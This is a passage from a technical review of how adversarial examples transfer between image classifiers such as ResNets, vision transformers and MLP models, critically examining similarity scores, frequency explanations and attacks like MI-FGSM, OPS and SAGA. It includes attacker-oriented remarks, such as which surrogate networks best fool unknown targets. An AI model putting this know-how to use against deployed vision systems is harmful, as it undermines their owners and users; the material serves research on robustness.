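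The score depends little on the attack, as long as the attack is strong. Scores from PGD and AutoAttack, which combines several strong attacks, had a correlation of 0.98 on eight representative networks. With Patch-Fool, an attack designed for transformers, the correlation was 0.91 over the pairs of ViT-S with each of the 68 other networks.

### Thirteen components

Hwang and colleagues described each network by 13 components to find out which design choices are associated with high scores. The broadest component is the base family: CNN, transformer, MLP model, a hybrid of CNN and transformer, or a design found by automated search. Others include the stem, the input resolution, the normalization layer, the activation function and the use of depthwise convolution. For each pair of networks, they recorded whether the two match on each component. ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, for example, differ on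 seven of the 13.

They then trained a gradient boosting regressor to predict SAT from these 13 entries. The regressor adds up 500 decision trees, each correcting errors left by the trees before it. To see how much it relied on a component, they shuffled that component's entries among the pairs and measured how much the predictions changed.

The base family mattered most. The stem and the input resolution mattered about as much as normalization, activation function or attention layers, while depthwise convolution mattered little. The result for attention covers only attention layers inside mostly convolutional networks, which the component list labels "2D self-attention". ViT, DeiT and Swin count as having none. Their self-attention is part of their base family, so the regression can't separate its effect from everything else that distinguishes transformers.

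Normalization and activation also rarely vary independently of the family. All ten networks labelled as transformers use layer normalization and GELU, whereas only one of the 39 labelled as CNNs, ConvNeXt, uses both. When two inputs almost always change together, a regressor can rely on either one, and shuffling one creates combinations that hardly exist among real networks. The ranking of components is therefore less certain than the finding that these choices matter as a group.

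Input resolution may also matter because of image resizing, which is unrelated to how the networks work. When two networks took images of different sizes, the researchers resized the adversarial example, and the regression would count any transfer lost to the resulting blur as an effect of resolution.

The 13 components omit model size and training recipe, both of which may be important. ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and a version of ResNet-50 with wider layers have identical entries, so the regression cannot detect any effect of depth or width. Some of the importance it assigns to the base family may be due to the heavy augmentation typical of transformer training.

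A few near-matched networks suggest that changing the stem affects transfer more than changing the normalization. Hwang and colleagues sorted the 69 networks into ten clusters with high transfer inside each. A ResNet-50 with group normalization, which computes its statistics over groups of channels within each image, was in the same cluster as the ordinary ResNet-50. ResNet-101-C, which replaces the 7 by 7 convolution in the stem with three small ones, was in a different cluster from ResNet-101. A ViT with 32 by 32 patches was also outside the cluster that contains ViT-S, which uses 16 by 16 patches. However, the networks compared may also differ in training recipe, and ResNet-101-C and the ViT with 32 by 32 patches were both in a mixed cluster that may just group networks that fit nowhere else.

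### Architecture against training

The same study held the architecture fixed and varied the training. For ResNet-50, the researchers trained 21 networks from different random seeds and 28 with different hyperparameters (learning rate, schedule and weight decay, which keeps weights small). They also collected 22 networks with different training regimes, including several kinds of augmentation and training on a billion unlabelled images. For ViT-S, they used 16 networks with different seeds, 9 with different hyperparameters and 7 with different training regimes, including distillation and self-supervised training, which uses images without labels.

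The table gives the mean SAT for each group. The percentages come from undoing the logarithm.

| What differs between the two networks | ResNet-50 | ViT-S |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | 4.23 (69%) | 4.21 (67%) |
| Learning rate and weight decay | 4.05 (57%) | 4.22 (68%) |
| Training regime | 3.27 (26%) | 3.44 (31%) |
| Architecture (average over all 69 networks) | 2.73 (15%) | 2.73 (15%) |

These percentages are geometric means, because they come from averaging logarithms and converting back. A geometric mean is never higher than the arithmetic mean. For example, two pairs with rates of 5% and 45% have a geometric mean of 15% but an arithmetic mean of 25%. The arithmetic mean over the 69 networks is therefore above 15%, by an amount that depends on how much the rates vary between pairs.

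Hwang and colleagues conclude that new architectures produce more diverse models than new training does. The ordering of the transfer rates supports this, but the training regime accounts for much of the drop. For ResNet-50, changing the regime alone lowers the typical rate from 69% to 26%, and the rate between different architectures is only 11 points lower, at 15%. On the logarithmic scale, the change of regime accounts for 64% of the total fall (0.96 of 1.50) for ResNet-50 and 52% for ViT-S.

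These shares are rough. The regimes include extra data and distillation, which the researchers had excluded from the set of 69, so the comparison probably overstates how much training varies among those networks. But the researchers acknowledge that the 69 architectures also differ in training recipe, so some of the remaining fall isn't due to architecture.

The 22 ResNet-50 networks are not perfectly uniform either, since they include the 50-layer version of the C variant, whose 101-layer version has the altered stem. Also, 2.73 is an average over all pairs of the 69 networks, while a closer comparison would use only the pairs that include ResNet-50 or ViT-S.

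### From similar design to high transfer

SAT can't show by itself that similar architectures share their failures, because it defines similarity as transfer. The regression avoids this circularity, since a network's components are known before anyone attacks it. But it shows only that networks with matching components tend to have higher transfer between them. Showing that a component causes the difference would require changing that component alone and retraining.

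The study does include a check that doesn't rely on transfer. If SAT measures similarity, two networks with a high score should make many of the same mistakes, so averaging their outputs should reduce error only a little. Over all 2,346 pairs, the correlation between SAT and the reduction in error from averaging was −0.32. The negative sign is as expected, but the correlation accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in that reduction.

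Averaging the two directions also hides large differences between them. With plain PGD at a budget of 16/255, Yu and colleagues found that examples from ResNet-50 fooled ViT-B/16 2.34% of the time, while examples from ViT-B/16 fooled ResNet-50 10.20% of the time. This pair would get the same SAT score as one with a rate of 6.27% both ways, although attacks succeed about four times as often in one direction as in the other.

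A shortcut that Hwang and colleagues propose for scoring a new network shows how common such asymmetry may be. The shortcut uses only the examples crafted on the new network and skips the reverse direction. Its scores have a correlation of 0.82 with the full scores, which sounds high, but the full score already contains the one-way rate as half of its average. If the two directions vary equally and have a correlation of $\rho$ with each other, the correlation between one direction and their average is

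$$\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}.$$

If transfer from $A$ to $B$ were unrelated to transfer from $B$ to $A$, the value would be 0.71, and a value of 0.82 implies that $\rho$ is only about 0.34. This estimate is approximate because it ignores the logarithm, but it suggests that transfer in one direction is a weak guide to transfer in the other, even among networks of similar accuracy.

### Measuring similarity without an attack

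A similarity measure that uses no adversarial examples would avoid the circle altogether. The usual candidate is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the internal activations of two networks. For one layer of the first network, build a table $K$ whose entry $K_{ij}$ says how alike the layer's activations are for images $i$ and $j$. Build a table $L$ in the same way for a layer of the second network, then centre both tables by subtracting row and column means. CKA is the cosine between the centred tables:

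$$\mathrm{CKA}(K,L) = \frac{\sum_{ij}\tilde K_{ij}\tilde L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij}\tilde K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij}\tilde L_{ij}^2}}.$$

A value of 1 means that the two layers group the images in the same way, even if the layers have different sizes.

Klause and Bunzel (2025) computed CKA for 20 CNNs from the torchvision library and compared it with the transfer of 14 attacks. The similarity scores covered a narrow range, from 0.32 between VGG11 with batch normalization and DenseNet-201 to 0.57 between two small networks designed for efficiency. A second score, which counts only layers at similar relative depths, ranged from 0.40 to 0.75. Neither score correlated consistently with transfer. Some correlation appeared for AlexNet, an early CNN, and for the VGG and DenseNet networks, but not for ResNets or for RegNets, a family of more recent CNNs.

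Their decision tree, which took the similarity score and the number of layers in each network as inputs, did better on some attacks, but mostly on those whose transfer rates varied little. For targeted black-box attacks, which don't use the surrogate's gradients, 96% of its predictions fell within one percentage point of the true rate, but transfer rates for these attacks averaged 94% with a standard deviation of only 3 points. Transfer varied most for untargeted PGD and FGSM, with standard deviations of 19 and 22 points, and for these attacks the tree's squared error was 19% higher than if it had always guessed the average.

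Even where the tree succeeded, it may not have needed similarity. Numbers of layers can identify individual networks, so the tree could have learned how fragile each target is. Targets did differ in fragility, with average transfer of 87% to the largest RegNet and 68% to SqueezeNet, a very small CNN. Comparing the tree with one fitted to the numbers of layers alone would show whether similarity improves the predictions.

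The transfer rates also look suspicious. Most attacks succeeded more often on other networks (above 90%) than on the network they were crafted on (about 87%). These included Carlini–Wagner attacks, which look for the smallest change that fools the surrogate and would normally transfer poorly. The counts may therefore include errors that have little to do with transfer, such as mistakes on clean images. If so, the lack of correlation is only weak evidence that CKA cannot predict real transfer.

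CKA is also only one of many similarity measures. *From Layers to Networks* (2026) describes a benchmark with 14 architectures and 24 existing measures, and reports that a measure's performance depends heavily on the task. Another measure might therefore succeed where CKA fails.

Within a single network, CKA and transfer do rise together. *Exploring Cross-Stage Adversarial Transferability in Class-Incremental Continual Learning* (2025) studied a classifier that learns new categories in stages. Adversarial examples crafted on later stages transferred better to the final version, and later stages were also more similar to it in both weights and activations. The architecture barely changes between stages, so the result links transfer to how much training has changed the network rather than to its design.

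These findings only weakly support practical advice. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) proposes that organizations test a model against at least one surrogate with high CKA similarity to it and at least one with low similarity. Testing varied surrogates is sensible, but the results for CNNs give little reason to expect that the surrogate with the highest CKA will be the most dangerous.

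### When robust training outweighs architecture

Adversarial training can affect transfer more than architecture does. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one, using PGD at a budget of 4/255 on 500 images that every network in the comparison labelled correctly. Examples from the ordinary ResNet-50 fooled the adversarially trained one on two images (0.4%), while examples from the adversarially trained one fooled the ordinary one 5.6% of the time. Examples from the ordinary ResNet-50 transferred better to ordinary networks with quite different architectures than to the adversarially trained ResNet-50, fooling ConvNeXt-B 3.4% of the time, ViT-B 1.4% and Swin-B 3.6%.

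The 0.4% rate is low largely because the robust target is hard to fool. Even an attacker with its weights succeeds only 32.2% of the time. The researchers therefore divide each transfer rate by the success rate of an attacker who has the target's weights. By this measure, transfer from the ordinary ResNet-50 to the robust one is about 1%. Among four robust networks of different architectures (ResNet-50, ConvNeXt-B, ViT-B and Swin-B), the corrected rates run from about 10% to 32%. The correction favours robust targets because it divides by a smaller number, but the raw rates among the robust networks are also higher, averaging 5.8%, compared with 2.8% from the ordinary ResNet-50 to the three other ordinary architectures.

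Wang, Zheng and colleagues add a similarity measure that doesn't use transfer. It marks each pixel value as +1 or −1 according to the sign of the loss gradient, or 0 where the gradient is tiny, and takes the cosine between two networks' maps. The cosine was close to zero for every pair that included an ordinary network and positive for pairs of robust networks, and transfer followed the same broad pattern. The measure separates robust from ordinary networks, but it can't rank architectures within the ordinary group. It is also symmetric, so it can't explain why robust networks are better surrogates for ordinary targets than ordinary networks are for robust targets.

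*Defense That Attacks* extends the comparison to 36 architectures, each with ordinary and adversarial training. The transfer tests use four small surrogate architectures and eight larger target architectures, with both kinds of training for each. The researchers ran a momentum attack with a budget of 16 on 2,000 images. The table shows the targets' average accuracy under attack, so lower values mean stronger transfer.

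| Surrogate training | Robust targets | Ordinary targets |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 13.16% | 26.58% |
| Ordinary | 48.09% | 32.88% |

In this experiment, changing the surrogate's training shifted accuracy by 35 points on robust targets but by only 6 points on ordinary ones. Robust surrogates did better both within and across the CNN and transformer families. The two families used different optimizers and training schedules, so it is hard to attribute any gap between them to architecture.

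Architecture family still mattered among networks with ordinary training. Transfer was strong from DenseNet-121 to DenseNet-201, from the smallest to the largest EfficientNet (a family of efficient CNNs), and from ViT-Tiny to ViT-Base. MobileNetV3, which borrows elements from EfficientNet, was also vulnerable to examples from EfficientNet. These pairs are direct evidence that networks with similar designs tend to share failures, though networks from one family often share a training recipe too.

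A more robust network is not always a better surrogate. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 networks by robustness and used one from each tenth of the ranking as a surrogate to attack the other defended networks with nine methods. The correlation between a surrogate's robustness and its transfer ranged from −0.5 to 0.5 depending on the attack. With only ten surrogates, a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance. Because every network in the test had a defence, the results also don't show how defended surrogates compare with undefended ones.

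## Transfer between convolutional networks and vision transformers

Architecture family affects transfer most visibly between CNNs and vision transformers. In the 2026 benchmark of Wang and colleagues, MI-FGSM examples from ResNet-50 fool ViT only 14.5% of the time, a quarter of the rate on VGG-16. PiT, a transformer that shrinks its grid of tokens from stage to stage, is fooled 22.5% of the time, and Visformer, a transformer that mixes in convolutions, 26.2%. Both rates fall between those of ViT and Swin. ViT is the hardest of the benchmark's seven ordinary targets to fool under every gradient-based and input-transformation attack. Errors on clean images inflate all of these rates somewhat.

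### Rates in both directions

The benchmark attacks its ViT surrogate with methods that alter the gradient inside the network, so it has no plain MI-FGSM rate to compare with the 14.5%. The modified attacks still suggest an asymmetry. Ten attacks from a transformer surrogate fool ResNet-50 at a median rate of 50.4%, while seventeen attacks that modify a CNN surrogate fool ViT at a median rate of 26.1%. The two groups use different methods, so the comparison is loose.

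The closest match for the plain attack is in *On Improving Adversarial Transferability of Vision Transformers* (Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues, 2021). They ran MI-FGSM with the same budget of 16 and the same ten steps on 5,000 ImageNet images that ResNet-50 and a small ViT both classify correctly. They counted an attack as successful when it changed the target model's prediction, which keeps most ordinary mistakes out of the figures. The surrogates included VGG-19 with batch normalization, MNASNet (a small CNN found by automated design search) and DeiT in several sizes. The table gives transfer rates in percent.

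| Surrogate | ResNet-152 | DenseNet-201 | Mean of 4 CNNs | ViT-S | ViT-L | Mean of 5 transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 47.0 | 57.3 | 48.6 | 28.4 | 12.8 | 27.3 |
| MNASNet | 54.3 | 64.1 | 52.1 | 40.6 | 18.9 | 38.5 |
| DeiT-T (5 million weights) | 45.6 | 53.3 | 45.7 | 96.4 | 63.8 | 71.8 |
| DeiT-B (86 million weights) | 44.7 | 52.1 | 45.4 | 84.7 | 57.5 | 65.4 |

Adversarial examples made on DeiT-B transfer to CNNs almost as well as those made on VGG-19, and they transfer to transformers more than twice as well. DeiT-B is therefore the safer choice for an attacker who doesn't know which of the two families the target belongs to. A larger transformer gives no advantage, since DeiT-B transfers slightly worse than DeiT-T, which has about one seventeenth as many weights.

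The MI-FGSM rows are also the safest to use from this study, because six of the nine FGSM rates for VGG-19 match the PGD rates to the second decimal place, which is almost certainly a copying error.

### What the 2021 studies found

Several groups measured cross-family transfer within a few months of the first vision transformers, and their conclusions seem contradictory. *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk, 2021) concluded that transfer between the families is remarkably low. The study tested seven ImageNet networks: three ViTs, two ordinary ResNets and two Big Transfer models (BiT), which are ResNets pretrained, like the ViTs, on a much larger photo collection. For each ordered pair, the researchers took 1,000 images that both networks classified correctly, ran FGSM, PGD and MI-FGSM with a perturbation budget of 0.062 (about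 16 on the 0 to 255 scale), and kept the highest of the three transfer rates.

The paper gives contradictory descriptions of which axis of its results lists the surrogates, but its worked examples show that the rows do. On that reading, adversarial examples made on ViT-B/16 fool ResNet-50 44.0% of the time, and those made on ResNet-50 fool ViT-B/16 23.8% of the time. The following rates, in percent, are averaged over ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/16 for the transformers and over ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 for the convolutional networks.

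| Surrogate family | ViT targets | ResNet targets |
|---|---|---|
| ViT | 90.0 | 42.2 |
| ResNet | 22.7 | 88.1 |

Transfer depends much more on whether the source and target belong to the same family than on the direction of transfer between families. It averages 89% within a family and 32% across families, while transfer from ViTs to ResNets is 19.5 points higher than the reverse. If transfer is the sum of source strength, target fragility and a symmetric pair term, as in the earlier formula, then ViTs are stronger sources by 10.7 points and ResNets are more fragile targets by 8.8. The within-family pairs share the same stem and have similar training, so 89% is probably a high estimate of transfer within a family.

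The BiT results show that the sum is too simple. Adversarial examples made on ViT-B/16 fool BiT-50 40.8% of the time, against 9.8% in reverse, a gap of 31.0 points. For ResNet-50 and BiT-50, the rates are 55.3% and 24.7%, a gap of 30.6. If the pair term were symmetric, the gap between ViT-B/16 and ResNet-50 should be only 0.4 points, but the measured gap is 20.2. Each entry is the best of three attacks on its own set of images, which adds some noise, but probably not 20 points. Some of the asymmetry therefore comes from the pairing of ViTs with ordinary ResNets, and averages of source strength and fragility can't account for it.

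The BiT results also show that convolution alone does not make networks vulnerable to the same adversarial examples. Transfer between the two BiT models is 24.9% in one direction and 28.0% in the other, so ViT-B/16 is a better surrogate for BiT-50 than the larger BiT model.

The direction reversed in some of the same experiments. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories, with a perturbation budget of 0.031, ViT-B/16 fooled ResNet-56 9.0% of the time, while ResNet-56 fooled ViT-B/16 22.2% of the time. All four transformers in that test, including one with a ResNet front end, fooled ordinary ResNets less often than the ResNets fooled them. On CIFAR-10 the usual direction held, at 13.9% compared with 9.0% in reverse. On ImageNet, a ViT-L/16 that takes 512-pixel images fooled ResNet-152 23.2% of the time, compared with 26.6% in reverse. Image size may contribute to these reversals,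 since ViTs normally enlarge small CIFAR images and a perturbation must still work after any resizing between networks.

Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, viewed transformers more favourably as surrogates. They used only FGSM, a one-step attack, at budgets up to 0.1 (about 26 on the 0 to 255 scale). Adversarial examples made on CNNs caused few errors on ViTs, while those made on ViTs caused more errors on CNNs. At large budgets, ViT examples were sometimes stronger against CNNs than examples from other CNNs. With iterated attacks at a budget of 16, Mahmood and his co-authors found the opposite for closely related CNNs. Examples from ResNet-152 fooled ResNet-50 89.4% of the time, compared with 44.0% for examples from ViT-B/16.

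*Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges, 2021) reports the same asymmetry for two attacks that use no gradients: Square Attack, which tries random coloured squares, and RayS, which searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong label. Examples crafted on transformers transferred to CNNs much more often than the reverse, so a quirk of transformer gradients is unlikely to explain the whole asymmetry. Part of it may instead come from the size of the changes, because an attack that searches for the smallest successful change makes larger changes on a more robust surrogate, and larger changes transfer better. Aldahdooh et al. observed that RayS made larger changes when it attacked transformers with convolutional or similar additions.

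Most of the apparent disagreement comes from different comparisons. In the same ImageNet results, a transformer is a weaker surrogate for a CNN than a closely related CNN is, but adversarial examples transfer better from the transformer to a ResNet than from the ResNet to the transformer. Yu and colleagues' later figures for ViT-B/16 and ResNet-50 show the same asymmetry, but with much lower transfer rates.

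### Spatial frequency

Shao and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the spatial frequencies that each family uses. Spatial frequency is the fineness of a pattern, low for a smooth shadow and high for a sharp texture. They argue that CNNs learn fine patterns that correlate with labels but carry little meaning, and that perturbations of these patterns are specific to the network. In their view, ViTs rely less on fine patterns, so an attack on a ViT has to disturb coarser features that other networks also use. If so, adversarial examples made on a CNN should have little effect on a ViT, while those made on a ViT should still harm a CNN.

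To test the premise about ViTs, they crafted PGD examples on each network, split the perturbation by frequency and added back only one part. The discrete cosine transform (DCT) rewrites a picture as a sum of wave patterns from coarse to fine. With a mask $M$ that keeps some of the waves, the filtered example is

$$x_{\text{freq}} = x + \mathrm{DCT}^{-1}\big(\mathrm{DCT}(x^{adv} - x) \odot M\big),$$

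where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. The table shows accuracy in percent at a budget of 0.01, about 2.6 on the 0 to 255 scale. The whole perturbation leaves every network below 2%.

| Network | Clean images | Coarse part only | Fine part only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 75.7 | 55.8 | 33.4 |
| ViT-L/16 | 79.2 | 50.2 | 47.5 |
| ViT-B/16 fed by a ResNet front end | 84.0 | 79.0 | 7.3 |
| MLP-Mixer-B/16 | 73.8 | 60.0 | 6.7 |
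| ResNet-50 (32x4d variant) | 77.6 | 59.0 | 3.3 |

The coarse part lowers ViT-B/16's accuracy by about 20 points and the ResNet's by about 19, so both families are vulnerable to coarse changes. The fine part nearly eliminates the ResNet's accuracy but leaves ViT-B/16 with almost half of its accuracy, as the explanation requires. However, the two parts differ greatly in size. The coarse mask keeps a 32 by 32 corner of a 224 by 224 grid of frequencies, about 2% of the total, and the fine mask keeps about 73%. Even ViT-B/16 loses more accuracy to the fine part than to the coarse part.

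Aldahdooh and colleagues report mixed evidence. In their frequency maps, perturbations from ResNet-50 are concentrated at low frequencies and those from ViTs are spread over the whole range, the reverse of what the explanation suggests. But when the attack limited the total change across all pixels, the ResNet perturbations were more widely spread than those from the two smaller ViTs.

Their compression test is more informative, because it measures damage instead of where a perturbation's energy lies. They crafted PGD examples on each network with a budget of 4/255 and saved them as JPEG files at quality 65, which discards fine detail. The error rate of ResNet-50 on its own examples fell from 98.7% to 27.9%, while that of ViT-B/16 fell only from 99.5% to 90.2%. Fine detail therefore caused most of the damage to ResNet-50 but not to ViT-B/16. VGG-16 was closer to the transformers, with an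 error rate of 73.8% after compression, so not all CNNs share this dependence on fine detail.

These experiments filter each network's own perturbations. A direct test of transfer would filter a CNN's perturbation and then try it on a ViT. The benchmark by Wang and colleagues includes something close to this, an attack called TIM (TI in Yu and colleagues' paper), which blurs the gradient and so favours coarse changes. Switching from MI-FGSM to TIM on ResNet-50 raises transfer to ViT from 14.5% to 15.3%, but lowers it to PiT from 22.5% to 16.5% and to Swin from 28.1% to 19.0%. If a ResNet's examples transferred poorly to transformers mainly because of their fine detail, blurring should have helped much more. Another attack, SSM, randomly rescales the image's frequency components at each step and reaches 50.7% on ViT, but it also raises transfer to VGG-16 from 57.9% to 88.8%. Varying the frequencies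 seems to help more than removing the fine ones, and it helps against both CNNs and transformers.

The frequency account therefore explains part of why ViTs withstand small perturbations better, and the evidence that it explains transfer is weaker.

### Patches and attention

The transformer's stem may also affect transfer. It splits the image into patches that do not overlap, so a ViT's gradient can line up with the borders of a fixed grid, whereas a CNN's sliding filters have no such grid at that scale. An adversarial example crafted on a ViT may therefore fit one particular grid, while one crafted on a CNN is not fitted to any such grid.

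Patch size affects transfer between transformers. In the CIFAR-10 tests of Mahmood and colleagues, adversarial examples made on ViT-B/16 fooled a separately trained copy of that model 99.6% of the time. They fooled ViT-L/16, which is twice as deep, 88.9% of the time, and ViT-B/32, which has the same depth as ViT-B/16 but patches 32 pixels wide instead of 16, only 57.1% of the time. Examples made on ViT-B/32 fooled ViT-B/16 84.1% of the time.

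Adversarial examples made on ViTs with larger patches also transferred better to CNNs. Examples made on ViT-B/32 fooled BiT-50 60.8% of the time and ResNet-56 18.6% of the time, compared with 43.4% and 13.9% for ViT-B/16, and the ordering was the same on CIFAR-100. Misalignment with the patch grid alone would not obviously explain why a coarser grid makes a better surrogate for CNNs, which have no grid. A simpler reading is that attacks on coarse patches disturb coarser features, which fits the frequency explanation better than the grid one.

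Global attention is the remaining structural difference. A perturbation that misleads a small filter might have little effect on a ViT, which weighs it against evidence from the entire image. Aldahdooh et al. argue that transfer from CNNs is weak because the perturbations mostly affect local features, to which ViTs are less sensitive.

The table of filtered attacks partly separates these design features. MLP-Mixer has the same 16-pixel patches as ViT-B/16 and also mixes information across the whole image, but with fixed weights. Its accuracy under fine perturbations is 6.7%, close to the ResNet's 3.3%, so patches and global mixing are not enough to produce the ViT's resistance. Attention is not enough either, since a ViT with a ResNet front end has global attention but scores only 7.3%. The plain ViTs, which combine raw patches with attention, score between 33% and 48%.

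That comparison still confounds design with training. The plain ViTs and the ViT with the ResNet front end were pre-trained on ImageNet-21K (14 million images), whereas the Mixer was trained on ImageNet alone. Comparing the plain ViTs with the one that has the front end is cleaner, because they share the same pre-training and attention but differ in how they turn pixels into tokens. The result agrees with the finding of Hwang and colleagues that the stem is among the components most closely associated with transfer.

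Further evidence for the role of attention comes from attacks that use the target's weights. Shao and colleagues ran AutoAttack with a perturbation budget of 0.001. ViT-B/16 kept 39.8% accuracy, while Swin-S, which computes attention within small windows, kept 7.9%, much like the ResNets. T2T-ViT, which merges neighbouring patches in its first layers, kept 12.9% with 14 transformer blocks and 20.8% with 24. These results measure a network's resistance to attacks computed from its own gradient. They would explain transfer only if networks that resist such attacks also resist attacks computed on other networks.

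### Sturdier targets or dissimilar ones

A low transfer rate from CNNs to ViTs could mean that ViTs are hard to fool with any attack, rather than that the two families process images differently. Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, found ViTs at least as robust as comparable ResNets to many kinds of input change, provided that the ViTs had enough pre-training data. Shao and colleagues agree that ViTs are robust but dispute the role of pre-training. A ResNet-50 pre-trained on 940 million images kept 24.7% accuracy under PGD at a budget of 0.001, compared with 28.2% for a ResNet-50 variant without that pre-training. ViT-B/16 kept 48.9%, and so did DeiT-S, which had no extra data.

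The advantage exists only at very small budgets. A budget of 0.001 is about a quarter of one step on the 0 to 255 scale, so rounding to whole pixel values in an image file would remove the perturbation. At 0.01, PGD leaves ViT-B/16 with 0.9% accuracy and the ResNet with 0.4%. At about six times that budget, Mahmood and colleagues brought every ImageNet network to 0% accuracy with both PGD and MI-FGSM.

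General robustness also fails to explain why transformers fool one another so easily, since a target that resisted everything would have low rates against all surrogates. In experiments by Naseer and colleagues, adversarial examples from VGG-19 fool ViT-L 12.8% of the time, while those from DeiT-B fool it 57.5% of the time. This gap suggests that ViT-L resists the CNN's examples because the two architectures are dissimilar.

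Transformers vary so much in robustness that knowing a target is a transformer does little to predict how easily it is fooled. Adversarial examples made on VGG-19 fool T2T-ViT-7, a small transformer, 47.7% of the time, about as often as they fool ResNet-152, but they fool the larger T2T-ViT-24 only 21.8% of the time. Naseer and colleagues note that networks with the same training but fewer weights are easier to fool, and that better training helps CNNs too, since BiT-50 is harder to fool than ResNet-152. Part of the apparent gap between families is therefore a gap between large, well-trained networks and small ones. The benchmark probably widens the gap between families because its CNN targets (VGG-16, MobileNet-v2, Inception-v3 and ResNet-50) are all old designs.

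In newer work on medical images, Curl and colleagues report transfer rates of 91.1% to 93.4% for ViTs, well above their rates for CNNs. These results appear to contradict the idea that ViTs are robust, but errors on clean images may account for much of the ViT rates, and probably inflated the CNN rates too.

Both explanations have some support. The ImageNet averages above suggest that the drop from about 89% within a family to 32% across families comes mostly from dissimilarity. The difference between the two directions seems to come partly from fragility, partly from source strength and, as the BiT comparison showed, partly from the particular pairing of source and target.

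### Whether the gap is a limit

A low transfer rate from CNNs to ViTs could mean that the networks have largely separate weaknesses, in which case no attack developed using only a CNN could do well on a ViT. It could also mean that they share weaknesses that ordinary attacks miss but a better attack would exploit. These explanations are easy to confuse because a measured rate is only a lower bound on the share of images for which some permitted change fools both networks.

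Attacking several CNNs together is a way to look for shared weaknesses, since an attack that must fool all the surrogates cannot depend on the peculiarities of one. In the benchmark of Wang and colleagues, the basic ensemble averages the predictions of ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3. Its success rates are 65.3% on Swin, 67.5% on Visformer and 52.6% on PiT, all roughly double the rates for ResNet-50 alone or higher. On ViT, its success rate is 32.2%, and more elaborate ways of weighting the surrogates do about the same, with 32.1% for AdaEA, 31.5% for SVRE and 33.0% for SMER.

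MBA samples many versions of a surrogate's weights from an estimated probability distribution and attacks them together, and it reaches 53.7% on ViT. Varying the weights of CNNs helped more than varying their architectures. This result casts doubt on the idea that CNNs lack the information needed to attack a ViT, however many are combined.

Earlier evidence had already shown that shared weaknesses exist. Mahmood and colleagues proposed a defence that picks at random between a ViT and a BiT model for each image, on the grounds that few examples fool both. They then broke it with an attack that has both networks' weights. Their self-attention gradient attack (SAGA) follows a blend of the two gradients,

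$$G = \alpha_k \nabla_x J_k + \alpha_v\, \phi_v \odot \nabla_x J_v,$$

where $k$ is the CNN, $v$ is the ViT, $\alpha_k$ and $\alpha_v$ are weights chosen by the attacker, and $\phi_v$ is a map of how strongly the ViT's attention depends on each part of the image. On ImageNet, SAGA succeeded 91.8% of the time. If the defence picks each network half the time, at least 83.6% of the examples must fool both networks, because the two failure rates have to average 91.8% and neither can exceed 100%. Perturbations that defeat a ViT and a CNN at once are therefore common at this budget. SAGA needs the ViT's gradient to find them.

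Using only ResNet-50, OPS fools ViT 90.6% of the time, PiT 95.3%, Swin 96.3% and Visformer 97.1%, with the same perturbation budget of 16 as MI-FGSM. The attack uses no information about the target, so the directions that fool ViT must already be present in ResNet-50's gradients, mixed with others that affect only ResNet-50. OPS combines the gradients from many altered copies of the image. This plausibly cancels the directions that affect only ResNet-50, since a direction that depends on the exact position or brightness of a pattern will not persist across the altered copies.

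This result shows that the 14.5% rate from ResNet-50 to ViT measures how well a ten-step momentum attack isolates the shared directions, and that the architectures allow a much higher rate. Attacks of intermediate strength also transfer better than the momentum attack. DIM, a 2019 method that randomly resizes and pads the image, reaches 27.5% on ViT. L2T, which learns which transformations to combine, reaches 63.2%, and DRA, which fine-tunes the surrogate, reaches 75.3%.

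OPS leaves a gap between the families. VGG-16 still classifies 1.2% of the OPS examples correctly, while ViT classifies 9.4% correctly, about eight times as many. All of the benchmark's untargeted rates come from a single budget of 16, which lets an attack change an image considerably. Plain PGD from an ordinary ResNet-50 hardly ever fools ViT-B at 4/255, and whether OPS would close the gap at that budget is an open question.

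An untargeted success is also weak evidence that two networks share features, because the attack might only erase the evidence for the correct label, leaving each network to pick its own wrong label. Targeted attacks are a stricter test. With 300 steps from ResNet-50, L2T makes ViT choose the intended label 41.5% of the time, and it succeeds slightly more often on Swin (84.3%) than on VGG-16 (80.5%). ResNet-50 and the transformers must therefore share some of the features that represent a label. The targeted success rates for OPS are much lower, at 13.0% on ViT, but they look unreliable. They are higher on every defended target than on any ordinary target except ResNet-50 itself, and no other targeted attack of this type in the benchmark shows that pattern.

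Other work from 2025 reports similar progress with transformer surrogates and more modest progress with CNN surrogates. JAD, the attack in *Latent Danger Zone* (2025), uses attention information meant to hold across architectures. With DeiT-B as the surrogate, it averages 93.58% over all CNN and transformer targets and 95.28% over the transformers, so its average on CNNs is only a little lower. These rates are close to those OPS achieves with a CNN surrogate. *ViT-EnsembleAttack* (2025) combines several ViT surrogates after altering each one, for instance by dropping some attention heads, and reports large improvements over earlier ensemble attacks on ViTs.

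*NAT* (2025) trains attacks on individual neurons in VGG-16 and tests them on 41 ImageNet models, far more than most studies use. With one attempt per image, the attacks fool seven transformers 25.0% of the time on average, compared with 18.9% for the best earlier method. The rate rises to 44.9% with 10 attempts and 53.5% with 40. The extra attempts require access to the target's answers, so the higher rates no longer measure pure transfer. They do suggest that different neurons in a VGG network lead to examples that work on different images, and that a single attempt uses only part of what the CNN has in common with transformers.

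## MLP models, hybrids and modernized convolutional networks

A ViT and a ResNet differ in stem, patch size, normalization and attention, so transfer between them can't show which difference matters. Networks that combine parts from several families make it easier to separate the effects of these features. ConvNeXt is a CNN with a transformer's stem, ResMLP keeps a transformer's layout but has no attention, and Visformer is a transformer that begins with convolutions. If attention alone determined which networks share failures, ResMLP and ConvNeXt should share failures with other networks that lack it.

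### Clusters that cross family lines

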